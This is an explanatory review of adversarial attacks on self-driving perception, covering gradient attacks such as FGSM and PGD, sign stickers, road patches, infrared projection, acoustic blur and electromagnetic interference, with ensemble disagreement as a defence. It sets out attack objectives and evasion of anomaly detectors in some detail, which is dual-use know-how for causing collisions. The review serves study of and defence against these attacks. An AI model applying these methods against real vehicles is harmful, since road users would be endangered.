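# Adversarial attacks on driving perception and the response of ensemble and conformal methods

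## What driving perception networks estimate and what an attack on them is

An adversarial attack on driving perception is a deliberate change to a camera image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that causes a neural network to output a wrong estimate of the road. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with imperceptible alterations that change a network's classification. Driver-assistance systems now steer and brake using the outputs of similar networks. Proposed responses include deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, and conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a stated chance of containing the correct one.

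### From the image to the steering and brakes

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues) divides a self-driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception interprets data from cameras and other sensors, planning turns that interpretation into a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into vehicle commands. Much of the experimental work on attacks uses OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Its vision network, Supercombo, has 6,472 outputs according to *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), but only a few kinds of output matter here.

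A sign class is a label such as "stop". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that a misread sign can lead to the wrong speed or a navigation error. An object box is a rectangle around a car or a pedestrian, usually with a class and a detection probability. If the network misses an obstacle, the car may not stop for it. Zhou and colleagues note that changing the class or the detection probability of the car ahead does not necessarily disturb cruise control enough to be dangerous. To cause a collision through cruise control, an attacker has to change the estimated distance or relative speed.

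OpenPilot steers using a lane model that, according to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), produces a left line, a right line and a predicted driving path 20 times a second. The planner averages these into one desired path. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes this average as weighted by the network's own confidence scores. A controller then picks the steering angle that best follows the path.

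The distance to the car ahead governs the throttle and brake. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) lists this distance and the lane path as the two key outputs that OpenPilot uses for control. Adaptive cruise control takes the distance and the relative speed, plans a speed for the next few seconds, and sets the pedals to match. Emergency braking applies a simpler rule to the same two numbers. In the version that Zhou and colleagues built for their simulator, the system divides distance by closing speed to get a time to collision. If v is the car's own speed in metres per second, the system warns the driver when the time to collision is below 2.5 + v/4.5 seconds, applies the brakes at 90% force below v/2.8 seconds, and brakes harder below v/5.8 seconds and again below v/9.8 seconds.

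Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) is 15 m behind another car and closing at 4 m/s. The true time to collision is 3.75 s, below the 5.0 s threshold for braking, so the brakes are already on. If the system estimated the distance as 20.9 m and the closing speed stayed the same, the estimated time to collision would be 5.2 s. That is below the 5.6 s threshold for a warning but above the one for braking, so the system would warn the driver without braking. Many production systems combine the camera with radar, which would usually reduce the effect of a camera error this size on braking. The reduction may not be enough to prevent a collision. In a simulated attack that Zhou and colleagues plot, fusion with radar reduced the distance error, but the cars still collided.

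### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, here scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, estimate the distance to a lead car from two camera images, each with 3 colour channels of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. An adversarial perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that an attacker adds to the image. Unlike noise, it is chosen to make the network's output wrong. An attacker can also alter the scene or the camera, but these physical attacks are harder to express as a list.

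A norm gives the perturbation a size. Two are in common use:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of a perturbation, and bounding it limits the total change. Bounding the L∞ norm limits how much each value changes but not how many values change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the defender assumes the attacker will use. Under L∞ with ε = 2/255, every colour value can change by up to two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, which a person would not notice. If all 150,528 values change by two steps, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 3.04, so a budget must be stated with its norm.

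The set of allowed perturbations is an assumption about the attacker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose this set to reflect how similar images look to people. They use an L∞ limit and leave better measures of similarity to later research. A sticker on a road sign exceeds any small L∞ limit but may still look harmless to a driver.

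### Two ways to compute an attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It produces the attacked image x′ from the original x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true answer, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. In training, an engineer computes how J changes with the weights and adjusts them to lower it. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how J changes with each colour value, which gives the gradient ∇ₓJ, with one entry per value. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the value has no effect), and multiplying by ε gives a change of the full allowed size in the direction that increases the loss. Because an L∞ limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can change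 even values with little influence by the full amount without reducing the allowance for others. Finally, the attacker clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, because a pixel cannot be brighter than full brightness.

An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all input values, and the best first-order step changes each value in proportion to its influence on the loss. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking the gradient's sign.

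If J is the squared error of a distance estimate, its gradient is zero when the estimate is exactly right, and it grows whether a car appears too close or too far. An attacker who wants a collision can instead maximise the estimated distance itself. Zhou and colleagues did this when they adapted a classifier attack to cruise control.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes a single large one:

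xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α, and then applies the projection Π. For an L∞ budget, the projection moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats, because the direction that does the most harm at the original image may not be the best one a few steps later. With one step of size ε from the original image, PGD reduces to FGSM.

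Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the final losses for each image were similar. They conjecture from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence is experimental and comes from small images, so a defence that survives PGD has passed a hard test but is not proven safe.

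### Why small changes add up

Suppose that the distance estimate were a linear function of the image, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per colour value. A perturbation δ then shifts the estimate by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget the largest possible shift comes from giving each δᵢ the size ε and the sign of wᵢ, and it equals

ε × n × m

where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. Let m be 0.005 m per unit, an illustrative figure and not a measurement. Taking one colour value from black to full brightness would then move the estimate by half a centimetre. With n = 150,528 and ε = 2/255, the shift is 0.00784 × 150,528 × 0.005, or about 5.9 m. A correct estimate of 15 m becomes 20.9 m, the figure at which emergency braking gave way to a warning.

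Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights had the same magnitude and a coin toss decided the sign of each change, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be ε × m × √n, about 1.5 cm. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 388 here and grows with image resolution.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument to explain adversarial examples. In their view, networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of very many inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on the linearity premise. It divided a network's inputs into regions where the network is exactly linear, and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Later work supports the dimension argument without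 relying on linearity. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step usually flips a yes-or-no output, and that for typical inputs the step need only be of the order of the image's L2 norm divided by √n. Their proof covers networks of constant depth with smooth activations and does not directly apply to trained ones. The 5.9 m is therefore best read as a first-order estimate, and the value for a real network may be higher or lower.

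Chen and colleagues tested the real network in OpenPilot on highway video, perturbing only the region around the lead car. For cars within 20 m, such as one at 15 m, the average change in estimated distance was 0.30 m under random noise, 18.34 m under FGSM and 34.45 m under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size. Between 20 and 40 m, the average change was only 4.25 m under FGSM and 8.43 m under Auto-PGD, probably because a more distant car fills less of the image. The ranking of the two attacks reversed on stop-sign detection, where a detector's average precision was 73% under FGSM and 95% under Auto-PGD, which is supposed to be the stronger attack.

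### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. An attacker with access to the weights is called a white-box attacker. Attackers could plausibly get this access for driving systems. Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker can buy or rent a car with the same software and reverse-engineer it, or read the code if it is open source.

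A black-box attacker, who lacks the network's weights, can send it many images and observe its outputs. SimBA, which Chen and colleagues include in their tests, picks a random direction, adds or subtracts a small step along it, and keeps the change if it lowers the probability of the true class. The attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute network, and such perturbations often transfer to the target. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that examples made for one network also misled others with different settings or training images. Transfer attacks are weaker than attacks with direct access to the weights. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on small photographs classified 46% correctly under white-box attack and 64% under transfer attack.

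An adaptive attacker also knows the defence, including any alarm based on uncertainty, and designs the attack to evade it. A white-box attacker has access to the weights but may not know that an alarm exists, so a white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive. Zhou and colleagues adapted their attack to the defences. They kept the perturbation within the noise that the sensor-fusion filter expects, avoided sudden jumps in the estimated distance that an anomaly detector could flag, and attacked only when the car was already close to the one ahead and gaining on it. With emergency braking, command limits and a simulated driver in place, 82.6% of their attacks succeeded. The same safeguards stopped every attack that used random or Auto-PGD perturbations. They did not include an ensemble or a conformal method, so the 82.6% figure does not apply to those methods.

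### Three separate questions

Three questions are easily confused when an attack reaches a network that also reports its uncertainty: whether the output is wrong, whether the uncertainty has risen, and whether the reported set still contains the true value. For the car at 15 m, an estimate counts here as wrong if it is off by more than 2 m, and the uncertainty counts as raised if the reported spread σ exceeds 1.5 m. The reported set is the interval from 2σ below the estimate to 2σ above it. Li and colleagues use intervals of this form but set the multiplier from calibration data. The multiplier of 2 used here is only illustrative, as are the estimates and spreads.

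| Estimate (m) | Spread σ (m) | Reported interval (m) | Output wrong? | Uncertainty raised? | 15 m inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 | 0.5 | 14.2 to 16.2 | no | no | yes |
| 15.2 | 3.0 | 9.2 to 21.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 16.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 to 17.5 | no | no | no |
| 17.5 | 1.4 | 14.7 to 20.3 | yes | no | yes |
| 20.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 to 21.9 | yes | no | no |
| 20.9 | 2.0 | 16.9 to 24.9 | yes | yes | no |
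| 20.9 | 4.0 | 12.9 to 28.9 | yes | yes | yes |

The answer in one column does not determine the answers in the other two. The missing combination (a tolerable estimate, raised uncertainty, truth outside) cannot occur with these thresholds, because any spread above 1.5 m gives an interval that reaches more than 3 m either way. A smaller multiplier would allow it. The fifth row is the most dangerous, because the estimate is 5.9 m too long and neither the spread nor the interval reveals the error. The sixth is also bad, though less obviously, because the interval would exclude the real car even though an alarm would sound.

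Experiments have produced several of these mismatches. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a classifier of handwritten digits, which then misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. When Jiao and colleagues drove a simulated OpenPilot car towards an adversarial patch on the road, the lane confidence instead dropped sharply as the car drifted from its lane. The drop did not help the unmodified planner, because it responded by relying less on the lane lines and more on the predicted path, which the patch had also bent. Uncertainty can also rise without an attack. Li and colleagues found wider intervals on clean images once the lead car was more than 20 m away, where it appeared as little more than a black pixel.

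## The kinds of image perturbation that mislead driving perception

Before a network receives an image of the road, light falls on the scene, objects reflect it, a camera turns it into numbers, and software passes the numbers on. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. The stage they choose determines what access they need, how closely they control the final image, and how well a norm describes the change.

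### Changes to pixel values

The most precise attacks alter an image's colour values after the camera has recorded them. The attacker needs access to the image stream inside the car, for example through compromised software. The perturbation budget limits how much each value can change, and within that budget the attacker's choice of loss function determines which output fails.

For each candidate box, an object detector outputs a position, a probability for each class and, in many designs, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object. If an attacker lowers the objectness score, a real car can disappear from the output. Raising the score over empty road makes the detector report objects that aren't there, which can trigger needless braking. An attack on the class probabilities can make the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign while the box stays in place.

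An attack that moves the edges of a bounding box can also corrupt the distance estimate, even if the class and detection probability stay the same. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image is s = fL/D, where f is the focal length in pixels, L is the object's real height and D is its distance. With f = 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high fills 100 pixels at 15 m. If an attack shortened the box by 28 pixels, to 72, a system that calculates distance from box height would place the car at 20.8 m.

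OpenPilot's network outputs the distance to the lead car directly. Chen and colleagues also tested it against Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control attack, which carries its perturbation over from one frame to the next as the lead car moves. This attack caused an average error of 29.62 m for cars within 20 m, somewhat less than Auto-PGD did. For stop signs, they tested YOLOv8, a popular object detector. Random noise hardly affected the distance estimates, but it lowered YOLOv8's average precision to 70%, slightly lower than FGSM did. Chen and colleagues don't report a common size for the noise and the FGSM perturbation, so this difference may only reflect how strong the noise was.

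The same study tested several defences, and each had a substantial drawback. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut the Auto-PGD error within 20 m from 34.45 m to 5.04 m, but cars more than 60 m away then appeared about 21 m too close. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the same error to 5.84 m, but the retrained network underestimated the distance to faraway cars by an average of 43 m under plain random noise. Repairing the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, reduced the error to 4.98 m but took one to two seconds per frame. At 14 m/s, a car covers nearly the whole gap in the 15 m example in one second. The experiments used recorded video, so a wrong distance never changed the car's speed or the next frame.

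These attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes in advance to raise the average loss over many images:

maximise the average of J(θ, x + δ, y) over images x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern used on every scene, and it requires no computation while the car is moving. But because the same pattern has to work everywhere, it usually does less harm on any particular image than a perturbation made for that image.

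### Objects placed in the scene

An attacker who cannot reach the car's software can change the scene instead. Stickers on a sign can hide it from a detector or make the detector misclassify it. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered harmless signs and logos so that a recognition system classified them as traffic signs. A printed pattern must fit within a limited area, use colours that a printer can reproduce, and avoid looking suspicious to passers-by.

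A printed pattern also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, whereas a pixel attack only has to work on one image. Attackers deal with this by optimising over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. Chen and colleagues give the version in Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), a sticker attack from 2018:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

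M is a mask that confines the pattern δ to the surface of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the first term penalises a large pattern. NPS is a penalty for colours that do not print well. Each xᵢ is an image of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ shifts, scales or rotates the pattern to match that view. The target y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants, so this J falls as the network's output gets closer to y*. Averaging over views usually makes the pattern less effective in any single view but more effective over the car's whole approach to the sign.

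The choice of views matters a great deal. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, point out that earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, although a real approach does not produce uniform sizes. If a car drives at constant speed v and its camera takes η frames per second, the camera model gives

number of frames per unit of size = ηLf / (v·s²)

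As a car approaches a sign, the sign looks small to the camera most of the time and grows quickly at the end. At 30 m it is half as tall in the image as at 15 m, and the camera takes four times as many frames for each pixel of growth. An attack optimised for sign sizes spread uniformly therefore gives too much weight to the large views, which last only a moment.

Sticker and poster attacks can be very effective on the detectors they were designed for. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and measured success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%.

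Patches can also go on vehicles or clothing. A patch on the back of the car ahead would affect either the distance estimate or the detection of the car. Chen and colleagues' attacks on OpenPilot give some idea of the possible effect on distance, because they changed only the region around the lead car. However, the changes were made digitally in the frame, so the results do not show how much printing, glare and viewing angle would weaken a physical patch.

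A mark on the road can mislead the lane estimate. A lane model outputs curves instead of classes, so the attacker needs a loss that rewards bending a curve. The controller that computes the final steering angle is generally not differentiable, so a gradient attack cannot target that angle directly. *Dirty Road Can Attack* instead optimizes the bend of the predicted lane. Its patch looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, leaves the real lane lines unchanged, and stays darker than they are.

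The attack counted as successful if it pushed the car out of its lane (a deviation of 0.735 m on a highway) in less than 2.5 seconds, the average driver reaction time. In 80 scenarios built from real driving recordings, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average. When Jiao and colleagues placed patches 40, 80 and 120 m ahead of a simulated OpenPilot car, the car drifted between 0.8 and 1.2 m. Both attacks assume the attacker has full knowledge of the lane model.

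### Light

An attacker can use projections, lasers, lamps or shadows to change how a sign looks without attaching anything to it. A projector can produce almost any pattern, but daylight makes the pattern fainter, and people can see it. A shadow looks natural but can only darken part of the sign. Light can also act on the camera directly. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a laser pointed at the lens controlled the traffic-light colour that the system detected.

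Attackers can use infrared light to alter a camera's image without people seeing the light. Typical camera sensors respond to wavelengths between 780 and 1,000 nanometres, while human vision ends at about 760. A filter in front of the sensor blocks this light, but many car makers leave it out because it makes the camera worse in low light and lane markings harder to detect, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). Infrared light gives the attacker fewer colours than a printer does, since it mainly raises the red values in the image.

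Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and made classifiers output a wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. Earlier infrared attacks could cause errors but not control which wrong label the classifier gave. Success rates reached 100% in the best conditions, which included tests from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. The attacker needed the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. The researchers also built a detector for infrared patterns on signs, which achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

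Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, tested an infrared display that an attacker can switch on for one vehicle and off for the next. They report high success rates against 12 classifiers on two signs at distances of up to 20 m. The display builds up its pattern over time, so the camera records the whole pattern only if the exposure is long enough. With ordinary cameras, this restricts the attack to dawn or night. Like the attack of Zimmer and colleagues, it depends on a camera without an infrared filter, so a carmaker could prevent both by fitting one, though this would somewhat reduce night vision.

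### Blur and interference in the camera

Sound can blur the images from cameras that have a stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement and compensates for it. Sound waves can disturb the motion sensor, so the stabiliser compensates for movement that has not happened. The resulting blur can erase the edges that a detector needs to find a car. The attacker has some control over the amount of blur but cannot choose individual pixel values.

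Electromagnetic interference acts on the circuits between the sensor and the processor. A camera sends its image row by row, and an injected signal can cause some rows to go missing. The processor then assigns the remaining values to the wrong colours, which produces strips of false colour across the picture. Liao and colleagues simulated this effect on 10,000 road images. In clear weather, one detector's average precision fell from 0.755 without an attack to 0.647 with one to six strips, and to 0.250 with 13 to 20. The estimate of the drivable area was less sensitive, and its overlap with the true area fell only from 0.908 to 0.790. The researchers compared their simulation with 300 images from real interference and found no statistically significant difference in the harm to detectors. This supports the simulation, although a sample of that size could miss a modest difference.

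Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, tested blur, interference and ghost objects on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the open-source simulator CARLA. The ghost-object attack makes bounded changes to pixels that overwhelm a detector with false positives. Both systems turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, and each drove a 1,130 m town route in dense traffic. The attacks affected only the cameras.

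The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. Colliding with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, colliding with a pedestrian by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route after three collisions with vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³, or 21.6.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
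|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (larger budget) | every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects (larger budget) | every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| Ghost objects (larger budget) | every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference (high) | every frame | 0.26 | 60.0 |
| Interference (high) | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
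| Interference (high) | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur caused the fall in score of up to 99% that Sahu and colleagues report. Transfuser still completed 65% of the route in that test, but its penalty was equivalent to about twelve collisions with vehicles. It scored similarly under continuous interference because it got stuck after about 3 m, without committing a violation, so a score near zero does not necessarily indicate dangerous driving.

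Interfuser scored only 74.2 without an attack because it drove cautiously and ran out of time. With blur in every 11th frame, it completed the route but incurred a penalty equal to one red-light violation, for a score of 70. The attack made it faster and less safe, although its score fell only slightly.

More frequent blur attacks consistently did more harm. Interference showed no such pattern, and some attacked runs scored higher than the unattacked one. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip of interference happens to cover something important. The scores also look like products of a few penalties, as they would if each setting were run only once. Because the test used one route and perhaps one run per setting, the severe effect of continuous blur is convincing, but the ranking of settings with closer scores is not.

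The same work proposes a detector that compares overlapping cameras and consecutive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples as clean, blurred, containing ghost objects or affected by interference. However, the researchers had trained it on the same three attacks in the same simulator, and no attacker tried to evade it. When they looked for unusual images without training on the attacks, they could partly separate blurred images from clean ones, but not images with ghost objects or interference.

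### From a misread frame to the car's behaviour

A wrong output in one frame often has no effect on the car. OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, and *Dirty Road Can Attack* calculates that a single misread frame at 72 km/h can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. To move the car 0.735 m, the attack has to succeed in many consecutive frames. Each success also turns the car slightly, which changes what the camera records next, so the attacker has to predict the car's movement when designing the patch.

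Object detections pass through a tracker before they reach the planner. A tracker accepts an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a series of misses. To examine the consequences, Wang and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs carrying five published attacks, measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated driving system. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

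The distances explain the contradiction. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, which was enough to keep it in the tracker. The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest that detector did not find the clean sign either. The same calculation gives a "success rate" of about 66% for an unaltered stop sign.

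A better-informed attacker can close much of this gap. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to use realistic sign sizes and focus on the distances at which the car still has room to brake. The rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to around 70% on average, ranging from 10% for one detector at 25 mph to 100% for several combinations. The original rate of zero also depended on the driving system's settings. One unmodified attack caused violations in half of the runs when the tracker dropped objects after five missed frames and the car braked gently. An existing patch printed on a T-shirt led to simulated collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

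Tests on production cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran much broader tests on four recent car models from popular brands, using two kinds of sign and three published attacks designed to hide signs, each generated using two research detectors. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car model in every run. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. All runs took place in sunshine at 5 mph, and the researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the driver's display.

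Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited for up to a minute. When the car then drove past the spot, it still behaved as if the sign were there. This makes hiding a sign much harder and creating a false one much easier. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The attack hides the sign throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so even with a probability of 0.5 at each chance it works 99.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

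Memory is probably not the main reason the attacks fail on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car whose stop sign disappeared had it. A simpler explanation is that attacks computed on research detectors often do not work on the different networks in production cars. An attacker who obtained a production car's network might do considerably better.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* reports real-vehicle trials of the road-patch attack in which the car hit dummy obstacles all ten times, with emergency braking switched on. The researchers injected a recorded sequence of attacked outputs into the car's software rather than laying a patch on the road. The trials therefore show what the car does after the lane estimate has gone wrong, but not how reliably a printed patch would cause the error.

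Closed-loop tests can also show which part of a system fails. The thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* applies FGSM and PGD at different points in a simulated lane-keeping system and measures the time to failure. In one configuration, the altered image reaches both the steering network and the lane detector, so the tests can separate errors in perception from errors in control.

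### Attacks on vision-language driving models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images together with text and produces a description of the scene, an explanation or a driving decision. An attack can distort the description, the decision or both. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares the effect of patches on several such systems in the CARLA simulator, and scores damage to scene understanding separately from the attack's success.

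*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that older physical attacks do not transfer easily to these models because the attacks target low-level outputs such as bounding boxes. The paper's camouflage pattern caused wrong driving commands in several models and improved on earlier attacks by 30% on the paper's metrics. This relative figure does not measure how often a car would do something dangerous.

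Recent work also considers attackers who lack access to the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one architecture also misleads another, and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes an attack for this setting. Their findings may not apply to production cars, since the commercial sign tests showed that transfer between research models poorly predicted results on those cars.

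### Weather, occlusion and vandalism

Rain, graffiti, or a branch in front of a sign can cause the same wrong output as an attack. But an optimised attack is found by searching for the change that does the most harm to a particular network, while the weather does not depend on the detector. Performance in ordinary bad weather is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attack could do.

Liao and colleagues tested a detector that, without an attack, scored 0.755 in clear weather, 0.800 in rain and 0.777 in snow. It probably did well in rain and snow because its training images included such conditions. Severe interference reduced the three scores to 0.250, 0.341 and 0.284. The small differences between kinds of weather mean little because the image groups contained different scenes, but interference had a far larger effect.

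Graffiti and adversarial stickers can be hard to tell apart by eye. An experimenter can distinguish them by replacing the pattern with a random one of the same size, contrast and position. If the error remains, covering that part of the sign was enough to cause it, but if the error disappears, the particular pattern mattered. The same comparison works for pixel attacks if the random noise has the same magnitude as the perturbation.

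Some deliberate attacks do not use optimised patterns. An attacker causes acoustic blur and coloured strips, but Sahu and colleagues did not tune them to the driving network in their experiments. Their effect resembles a severe camera fault that the attacker can trigger at will.

### Which perturbations a norm budget describes

A small L∞ or L2 budget describes changes to pixel values well, because the attacker sets the values directly and keeps the changes small to avoid notice. The ghost objects in *AD2* also belong to this group. Most other attacks are naturally limited in other ways.

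| Perturbation | What limits it | Does a small norm budget describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, ghost objects | size of the change to each value | yes |
| Stickers, patches, road marks | area, position, printable colours | no, a few values change a lot |
| Projections, infrared, shadows | brightness, colour range, lit area | only if the light is very faint |
| Acoustic blur | length and direction of the smear | no, values change sharply at edges |
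| Electromagnetic interference | number and position of strips | no, whole rows change colour |

A patch that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image and changes each colour value inside it by half the full range has an L∞ norm of 0.5, about 64 times the budget of 2/255. Its L2 norm is about 19, against 3.04 for a change of 2/255 to every value. A budget large enough to include the patch would also allow changes that make the whole picture unrecognisable, and no network could be correct on all of them.

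The norm of a physical pattern also changes as the car moves. A sticker's height and width in the image are inversely proportional to distance, so its L2 norm roughly triples as the car approaches from 45 m to 15 m. A more natural limit is an area on the sign, or a mask within which the attacker can change the image however they like.

Blur shows the opposite problem with norms. Shifting an image by one pixel barely changes how it looks to a person, but can greatly change the values along every sharp edge. A limit on the smear's length describes the attack with one or two numbers, which a norm over 150,528 values cannot do.

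Even for pixel attacks, the budget ε limits the change to each frame, but not how many frames the attacker changes or how far the car drifts as the errors accumulate. An attack with the same ε can therefore move the car 0.3 mm sideways or out of its lane, depending on how long the attack lasts.

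## Ensemble disagreement as a warning sign

When an attack makes one network confidently wrong about a distance, a second network may still estimate it correctly. A deep ensemble measures the gap between the networks' estimates.

### Combining several distance estimates

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data and run on the same input. In the standard version, which *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) applies to engineering simulations, the members share one architecture and differ in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. Li and colleagues, who use an ensemble for cruise control, also give the members different architectures. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that papers on medical image segmentation often incorrectly apply the term "deep ensemble" to models trained on different parts of the data, whose disagreement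 partly reflects examples that some of them never had in training.

Each member i of Li and colleagues' ensemble outputs an estimated distance μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Nobody can label an image with its correct variance, so the members have to learn it from their distance errors. Training minimises

log σᵢ² + (d − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where d is the true distance. For a fixed error, this loss is smallest when σᵢ² equals the squared error. A member therefore learns to output a variance close to its average squared error on similar images.

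To combine m members, imagine picking one at random and drawing a distance from its distribution. The mean of the draws is μ, the average of the μᵢ. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and the mean square for member i is σᵢ² + μᵢ². The total variance is therefore

σ² = (1/m) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ²

which rearranges to

σ² = (1/m) Σ σᵢ² + (1/m) Σ (μᵢ − μ)²

The first term is the mean of the members' own variances, and the second is the variance of their estimates. The square root of the second term measures the members' disagreement in metres.

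Suppose three networks each estimate that the car is 15 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An attacker then adds a perturbation computed only for the first network.

| Image | Estimates (m) | Mean (m) | Disagreement (m) | Total σ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.8, 15.0, 15.2 | 15.0 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| One member attacked | 22.0, 15.4, 15.1 | 17.5 | 3.18 | 3.22 |

Nearly all of the total variance comes from the members' own variances on the clean image (0.25 of 0.277 m²) but from their disagreement under attack (10.14 of 10.39 m²). The mean is now 2.5 m too long, which counts as wrong, but σ is more than twice the alarm threshold of 1.5 m. The interval within 2σ of the mean (11.1 to 23.9 m) still contains the true distance.

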